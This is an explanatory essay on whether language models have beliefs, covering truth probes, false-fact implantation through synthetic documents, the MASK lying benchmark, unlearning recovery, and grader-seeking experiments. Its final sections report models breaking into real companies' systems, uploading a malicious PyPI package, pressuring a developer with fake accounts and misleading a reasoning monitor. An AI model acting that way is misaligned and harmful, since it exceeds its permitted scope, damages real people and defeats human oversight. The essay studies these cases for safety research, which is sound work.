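*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple positive statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions, where earlier probes had also failed, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored near 0, meaning they were almost always wrong, but those from the middle layers worked well. Perhaps the early layers associate Paris with France before the network has taken the word "not" into account. If so, some of the earlier failures came from probing too early a layer, and a network can have a fairly coherent marker of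 truth in one layer and lack one in another.

Other changes of wording also lower probes' scores. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained new probes on each altered version, so that a low score would reflect the network's activations and not just a probe's unfamiliarity with the style. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on the original versions of some simple statements. Scores fell steadily as the wording became less like ordinary text, and the same happened with the other datasets and the nine other models.

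Haller and colleagues conclude that what models know is tied to superficial features of how people usually word it. The model's performance fell even faster when they asked it directly whether each statement was true, which weakens the objection that their probes could have missed information by reading only the activations for the last token of each statement. It is still unclear how much of the drop in performance is a failure of belief. Typos also make sentences harder for people to understand, and someone who can't follow a garbled sentence about Paris still believes that Paris is in France.

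The evidence on uniformity looked contradictory for a while. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes could transfer between sets of trivia questions but generally failed on new kinds of task. It concluded that models have no universal direction for truth. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

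Both results make sense if a network has several markers of truth, some general and some specific to a subject. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic or in fiction, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four. But probes trained on them scored only about 0.55 on two further sets, in which the model flattered a user or had been told to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed even though training on one kind of statement didn't find it.

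They also found that the angle between two probes can mislead. Suppose one probe gives two activations the weights (1, 5) and another gives them (1, −5). The cosine of the angle between them is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, so they point in almost opposite directions. But if the second activation never varies, the two probes rank every statement identically. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

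cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / √((*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A)(*w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B))

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the activations, which describes how they vary together. In the example, the corrected cosine is 1. Across pairs of datasets, the corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Two truth directions at right angles are therefore weak evidence by themselves that two tasks share no marker.

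The general direction did badly on the standard of use. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues pushed activations along different directions and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer to a factual question relative to a wrong one. The subject-specific directions helped slightly on average, and the general one did slight harm. They suggest that the general direction may just be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. The effects were small, and factual questions favour directions that come from factual statements. Still, the model may not use the general direction, even though it came closest to being a uniform marker.

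A probe trained on facts about the world also gave high scores to statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". The probe may be detecting a belief about what happens in *The Lord of the Rings*, or something weaker than belief, such as whether a claim fits the network's current context.

The failure on flattery is hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. But a model told that the user has a doctorate in mathematics might have been persuaded. In that case, it would believe the new answer, and a truth probe would be correct not to classify the answer as a lie.

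### Implanting false facts

With ordinary facts, it is hard to tell a marker of what the model believes from a marker of what is true or widely accepted, because these mostly coincide. Giving the model a false belief would separate them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with 24 falsehoods of varying plausibility. Some were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Some were subtler, such as that children dream in black and white. Others were invented news from just before or after the end of the model's training data.

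They compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The first used a persuasive prompt, the best of 20. The second edited the weights that seemed to link a subject to a fact, similar to how Meng and colleagues had changed where GPT-J placed the Eiffel Tower. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the falsehood were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

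Slocum and colleagues then measured how deeply the model held each falsehood. To test generality, they gave it tasks in which the falsehood mattered only indirectly. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the falsehood, or had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the falsehood looked like an ordinary fact in the model's activations.

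| Test | Persuasive prompt | Edited weights | Training on documents | Standard it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model apply the falsehood in other tasks? | Usually | Rarely | Usually | Use |
| Does it keep the falsehood under challenge? | Often not | Rarely | Usually, unless the claim is absurd | Coherence |
| Does a probe trained on ordinary facts read it as true? | Usually | Less often | Usually, unless the claim is absurd | Uniformity |
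| Does it escape a probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods? | Rarely | Rarely | Only if very plausible | Uniformity, more strictly |

The tests match the four standards only loosely. Estimating a maintenance budget tests coherence as well as use, since the model has to combine the falsehood with other things it has learned. None of the tests measures accuracy, because the implanted claims are deliberately false. Accuracy is relevant only at an earlier stage, when the researchers check that their probes give correct results for ordinary facts.

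The prompted models applied the falsehood in other tasks, and ordinary truth probes classified it as true, but the models often gave it up when challenged. So a probe that classifies ordinary facts correctly can also label a claim true when the model uses it without believing it. This supports the weaker reading of the Frodo result, that such probes detect what fits the current context.

The stricter probes were meant to avoid this mistake. The researchers trained 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts it already knew. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to separate true from false, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact. The probes caught most of the falsehoods. But where the model had learned from documents, they missed all the invented news from after the end of its training data and three of the five items from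 before it. Linear probes of this kind could not distinguish these claims from true ones. Catching the other falsehoods doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, however. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

Beliefs implanted through documents were hard to shift. They usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents and grew stronger with more. When a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, had up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about an implanted claim, more thinking didn't consistently weaken its belief, and it changed sides partway through at most 10% of the time. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This is good evidence of coherence and suggests that Haller and colleagues' lower scores on translated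 sentences needn't mean that a model no longer represents the facts.

A reasonable person, though, would become less confident after learning that someone had been feeding them false information. The fairest test is therefore to compare how firmly a model holds the claim with how firmly it holds ordinary facts under the same pressure.

### Believing and pretending

To study what stops a model from taking in a falsehood, Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a second version, they listed which claims were false. The notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but made little or no difference to the others, even though the models could easily tell, if asked, that such documents were untrustworthy. Most people who read a newspaper with that notice on every page would not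 end up believing it. If beliefs have to respond to evidence about their sources, this result is a reason to doubt that the models had formed beliefs in the full sense.

Instructing the model to pretend did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began by telling it the claims were false and that it must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered correctly. It had practised asserting the same falsehoods without coming to believe them. Slocum and colleagues think this training changed whatever the model uses to play a role but not its ordinary answers. The instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a network can hold the same content in more than one way.

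In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to believe any claim placed in a special tag, including claims it had never seen. They trained it on invented documents about thousands of falsehoods, and each document began with the relevant falsehood in the tag. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about new falsehoods, this happened 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after training on 10,000.

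To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle layers into the words those activations made more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words came up much more often when the tag contained a falsehood. After training, falsehoods in the tag looked like truths on this measure. But the model gave up its claims more easily under pressure than models that had learned a single falsehood from documents. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes the behavioural tests less trustworthy, because a model could learn to keep quiet about the source of a claim without believing the claim.

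As a side effect, training models on a single falsehood in the usual way made them worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as an "Ondari River". Some of what looks like belief in one implanted claim may therefore be a general readiness to accept claims.

Even a successfully implanted claim may meet some of the standards and not others. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected the model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. Yet when they showed the model a text stating the same law and asked what was wrong, it could correctly identify the law as false. The model met the standard of use when solving problems, but not the standard of coherence, because its responses in the two settings conflicted. Neither response necessarily revealed a real belief, since the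 model may have learned only two separate ways of responding that training never brought together.

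## Do claims about lying, hidden knowledge and forgetting need a criterion?

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity. If the model taught that law to a student, would it be lying? There is a simple argument that nobody can answer questions like this without an account of what separates a belief from a stored record.

The argument for a criterion starts from the usual definition of a lie, a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept. It also assumes that storing information isn't the same as believing it. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, often couldn't name her son. If a model like this names the wrong man, it has made a mistake, even though its weights contain the right answer in some form. So finding the truth somewhere inside a model that has stated a falsehood isn't enough to show that it lied. We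 would also have to show that the model believed the truth, which requires a way to tell beliefs from records.

I find the premises hard to deny, but the conclusion is ambiguous. A "way to tell" might be a general theory of belief or just a test that works in the case at hand. Courts have convicted people of perjury for centuries without a theory of belief, for example by relying on a letter in which the witness wrote the opposite. The letter is good evidence because we know a lot about what people want and why they write letters, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

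### Definitions that avoid the deceiver's beliefs

One way to avoid the argument is to define deception without referring to the speaker's beliefs. In a 2023 survey, Peter Park and colleagues defined it as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They explained that an AI system can do this without literally having beliefs or goals. Suppose a sales chatbot falsely tells every customer that an offer ends tonight, because training rewarded it for sales. Under this definition it deceives them, even if nothing inside it represents when the offer ends.

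That is enough for many purposes. The company could measure how often customers end up misled, and retrain the chatbot until the number falls. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly holds that developers can measure and reduce flattery without deciding whether the model means to deceive anyone.

But the definition only works in practice if somebody can find out the truth. If a system is better informed than everyone who checks it, nobody can count the false beliefs it causes. The definition also still refers to the listener's beliefs, and the listener may be another AI system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses an experiment in which a model learned to write loan summaries that favoured applicants of certain nationalities without alerting a second model that monitored it. To say that the first model deceived the second, we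 would need an account of what the second believed.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, also in 2023, kept a condition about the deceiver's beliefs but defined belief by behaviour. On their account, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe a falsehood that the deceiver doesn't believe. A system believes a claim if its choices respond to whether the claim is true and it acts as it would if it had observed that the claim was true. If the chatbot also schedules the company's advertisements on the basis that the offer runs until Friday, it believes that the offer runs until Friday. This definition is close to interpretationism, on which a claim about belief needs only to yield good predictions. The definition is itself a criterion, so it doesn't show that we can do without one.

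Other researchers think people should use mental words much more sparingly. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into the animals' signs. Later analysis of a chimpanzee named Nim suggested he was largely imitating his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the AI research, including experiments without proper controls and the use of words such as "pretend" without a clear theory to support them.

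Their criticism is a reason to want a criterion, at least for anyone who keeps using the words. Someone who writes that a model lied should be able to say what result would have shown that it didn't. If they can't, they can describe the behaviour instead, for example by writing that the model gave the user one figure, then a different one when asked again.

### Why answers and bets aren't enough

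The commenter duck_master, who was willing to credit the orbiting rock with knowledge, proposed a stricter test for agents, in which an agent knows an abstract fact if it answers correctly when asked or would bet heavily on it. Flint agreed that this is a good way to measure knowledge when the test is available. But he pointed out that a deceptive system might lose money now to convince us that it isn't very intelligent, so that it can turn on us later.

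A standard method of paying people for honest forecasts shows how this could happen. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes one version, in which you pay someone 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if a claim turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false, where *x* is the probability they announced. If their real degree of belief is *p*, they can expect

*p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²)

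This is highest when *x* = *p*, and announcing any other number costs them (*p* − *x*)² on average. Someone who is 90% sure but announces 10% loses 64 cents on average. That is a good reason to be honest if they care only about the payment. A system that gained more than 64 cents' worth of something else by seeming ignorant would announce 10%. The researcher could raise the payment, but without knowing how much the system gains by seeming ignorant, they couldn't tell when it was high enough.

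Flint therefore wanted to examine a system's internals without relying on its answers. This approach needs a criterion even more, because activations aren't labelled. A researcher who finds a pattern in them has to decide whether it is a belief, a record or a representation of what somebody else thinks.

### Lying under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, accepted both premises of the argument and supplied a modest criterion. They wrote 1,500 test cases, each about a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). In each case they gave the model a prompt with an incentive to state a falsehood, and separately asked it about the claim neutrally.

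The researchers treated a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief if the model gave the same answer three times. For yes-or-no claims, its answers to two related questions also had to be consistent. They counted a model as lying if it contradicted its belief under pressure.

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently "above 5%" | "Not above 5%" | Lie |
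| Consistently "not above 5%" | "Not above 5%" | Honest but inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | "Not above 5%" | No belief, so no lie |

This separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests had confused. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to lie more. This may be partly because a model that contradicts itself has fewer beliefs to lie about (see the last row of the table), and Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

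As a check, the researchers told GPT-4o to step out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. But both the check and the benchmark rely on the assumption that a model's answer in one setting reveals what it believed in another.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives two reasons to doubt that assumption. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is guarding documents under the White House and has to answer the President's question about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked Gemini who would most likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. Ren and colleagues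 had tried to exclude obvious fiction, but if the model took the prompt as a writing exercise, it wasn't trying to make anyone believe that the documents were safe.

In the other example, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers had great difficulty making it stop. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers suggest that the original prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, although a test that inferred its belief from an ordinary conversation would classify the claim as a lie.

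Even when a model says something it believes is false, it may not be trying to deceive. The paper describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it kept whining at an owner who obviously didn't believe it, habit would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could run a similar test on a model by telling it that the listener already has the correct figure. A model that states falsehoods to mislead should then change its approach, while one with a fixed habit might not.

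These difficulties also affect tests that look inside a model. To test whether a probe detects lies, researchers need examples already labelled as lies or honest statements. If the examples come from role-play, the probe may only detect role-play. Some models write out a plan to deceive before they answer, which makes labelling easy, but a detector tested only on those cases might miss lies that the model didn't plan in words.

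So a charge of lying needs a notion of belief, because neither a record of the truth nor a correct answer in some other conversation is enough. But the notion can be limited. The accuser has to show only that the model was treating this particular claim as false when it asserted it, and doesn't need a marker of truth that works for every subject. The best evidence would be an action. Suppose a coding model tells its user that all the tests passed, then spends an hour trying to fix a failed test. Its work makes little sense unless it was treating the report as false. In a conversation without any actions, researchers can usually only compare the claim with other things the model says.

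### Hidden knowledge and the guarded diamond

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The owner would see nothing wrong, but the predictor's activations might represent that the diamond was gone.

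To find out, the developers train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. The worry is that this training could teach the reporter to do either of two very different things.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates the predictor's state | Reporter that works out what a person would think |
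|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it openly | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last row separates the two reporters, and the developers can't label it correctly if the photograph has fooled them too. They could stage some thefts with photographs themselves, so that they know the correct labels. But a reporter might then learn to report what developers who know about photographs would think, and still be wrong about any trick they haven't thought of. Christiano and colleagues also considered rewarding the reporter for being simple, but objected that modelling a person might be simpler than translating the predictor's representation of the world, which might have no single state for "diamond".

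If the owner only wants to know whether the diamond is safe, the developers don't need to show that the predictor believes anything. A record is enough, as long as some reader can reliably extract the answer from it, even if the reader does most of the inference itself.

To tell the two reporters apart, the developers also need a theory of content. The activations may contain information both about the diamond and about what a person would think, and the developers need to know which of these a given state represents. A faithful reporter should repeat the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor represents a glass copy as the diamond, the reporter should answer that the diamond is there. Developers who checked the reporter only against the truth would count this answer as a failure, although the reporter did what they wanted.

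Saying that the system *hid* the theft is an even stronger claim, because it implies that the system used the fact that the diamond was gone when deciding what to tell people. A predictor that only forecasts the camera's picture hasn't hidden anything, even if its activations contain information about the theft, because it had no way to report that information.

### Has the model forgotten?

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous information, such as instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, from a trained model. They train it further until it stops answering questions on the subject. Researchers call this unlearning. The information might then be gone from the weights, or the model might just have stopped producing it.

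In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found a way to test this. They took facts that can't be worked out from one another, used an unlearning method on all of them, and then retrained the model on only some. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the other facts, so if it started getting those right again, they must still have been in the weights. For information from the original training, the retrained models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had on the held-out facts before unlearning.

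The same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that recovery can take even less. They studied RMU, a leading unlearning method, and found that training on ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the hazardous abilities. Those examples couldn't have contained the missing facts, so RMU had mostly blocked access to the information rather than removed it.

We should not conclude that these models were lying when they answered incorrectly. By MASK's standard, a model that consistently gives the wrong answer in neutral settings believes that answer. Retraining a copy shows that the original had a record of the truth, but not that it treated that record as true.

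A record may be dangerous even if it doesn't count as knowledge. Someone who wants to make a weapon cares whether they can get instructions out of the model, not whether the model believes them. So the right notion for safety is usable information, judged by what an attacker can extract. That depends partly on access. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can retrain it to give the instructions. If the company keeps the weights secret and only lets people ask questions, the record is harder to exploit, unless someone steals the weights or finds a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards.

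"The model has forgotten" can mean that it no longer produces the information in ordinary use, or that no attacker with a given budget could recover it. The first claim may be enough for a school choosing a homework assistant. A developer about to publish the weights needs the second, and asking the model questions isn't enough to support it.

Two later studies, both from 2025, found more thorough methods. Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to imitate the outputs of a model that had been through unlearning. The new network resisted retraining much better, presumably because it had copied the old model's behaviour but not the underlying record. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's original training data. Their models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text. However, the models could still use the dangerous information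 when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with no record of something in its weights may still be able to help an attacker who can look it up.

### Beliefs about graders

Developers also want to know what a model believes about its own situation, such as what it believes about the grader, the program that scores its answers in training. A model that tries to get high scores from the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

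To separate these possibilities, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues implanted claims in models through invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

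| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents had to contrast the grader's preferences with another party's because, in earlier experiments, models that learned only what one party preferred often inferred that everyone else preferred it too. A model might then follow the grader's preferences to please its users.

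Højmark and colleagues required the implanted belief to change what the model does, not just what it can recall. In early experiments, models could state an implanted claim when asked directly but often failed to use it in a task. This is a practical example of the difference between a record and a belief. The researchers then changed the training so that models recalled the claims more readily without being asked, though on some tasks they still seldom did.

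A large difference between the two copies is therefore good evidence both that the model acts on the claim and that it is inclined to do what the grader rewards. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the early version of o3 might have been less inclined to do what the grader rewards, or the claim might have influenced it less for some other reason. Results from 14 coding tests make that other reason less likely. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader, but their response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply been better at acting on implanted claims, both effects would probably have grown.

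This experiment requires only a functional notion of belief. As long as the model acted as though the claim were true, calling the implanted state something other than belief wouldn't change the result.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The prompts described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to Claude treating the real systems as part of the exercise.

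That explanation attributes a false belief to Claude. If the belief caused the attacks, the main failure was in the set-up. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and said it was no longer confident in the explanation, because the explanation relied only on what Claude said it believed.

In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. To find out whether it could have recognised the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. So copies with the same weights could use the information, but the model's earlier work in the session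 led it to read the evidence differently.

Anthropic also edited the record of the session and let the model continue. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real shortly before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, as it had without the edit. But when they inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

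People usually infer someone's beliefs from their actions and goals. Here researchers were unsure about both the model's belief and its goal, a difficulty that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* had described the year before. The model might have believed that its target was simulated, or it might have suspected otherwise and carried on. If it had been completely indifferent to real harm, the outright statement shouldn't have stopped it. If it had made an honest mistake, weaker evidence that changed what it wrote should also have changed what it did. The results would fit a model that thought its target might well be real but would stop only when it was almost certain. In a person, we would call that recklessness, one of two faults Anthropic identified, along with biased reasoning about the evidence.

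This account is still too simple, because the model was probably in part just continuing what it had been doing. When the researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the named targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder. The reminder meant the same thing in both cases, and a stable belief about what was allowed wouldn't fade so quickly.

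The claim of a false belief is better supported for another model in the assessment, an internal research model that broke into several companies' systems. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed this point with a statement added to the model's reasoning that the environment was real, the model backed off within ten turns every time, but it never did when the added statement was that the environment was simulated. Its behaviour clearly depended on whether it treated its targets as real. However, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays with no added statement, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky.

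A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead, so the relevant belief was about permission. Testing only for belief in a simulation would have missed it.

Looking inside Mythos 5 didn't settle the question. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. For 19% of the actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the description suggested that it was real. The tool sometimes makes things up, and even a correct description might only show that the activations carried the information, not that the model used it. Anthropic's scoring system for a later model reflects this difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation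 awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, quotes the scale, which gives a state 6 or more out of 10 only if the internal evidence connects it to something the model does, and at most 5 if it is present without that connection. The post points out that a high score still leaves open how much the model's behaviour would have changed without the state.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, and had created fake accounts to press the person to accept it. The researchers replayed the session in a simulation, adding to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information that implied the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. When asked in a separate run, the model usually answered after about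 four additions that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers to the questions may have been sincere, even though they didn't match its actions. People who text while driving will usually agree, if asked, that it is dangerous. The question makes them consider the danger, which they weren't doing at the wheel. Among the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, those that attacked had mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs. The gap between answers and actions also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when questioned separately, they said an attack would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap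 when the question was simply whether the person was real.

To predict what such a model will do, researchers therefore need to find out which claims it acts on during the task, by changing the evidence and watching what it does. Asking the model isn't enough, and its explanations are particularly unreliable here. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the person was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, though many human programmers also use such files. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, whereas careless mistakes would have gone both ways. Anthropic found that an automatic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.
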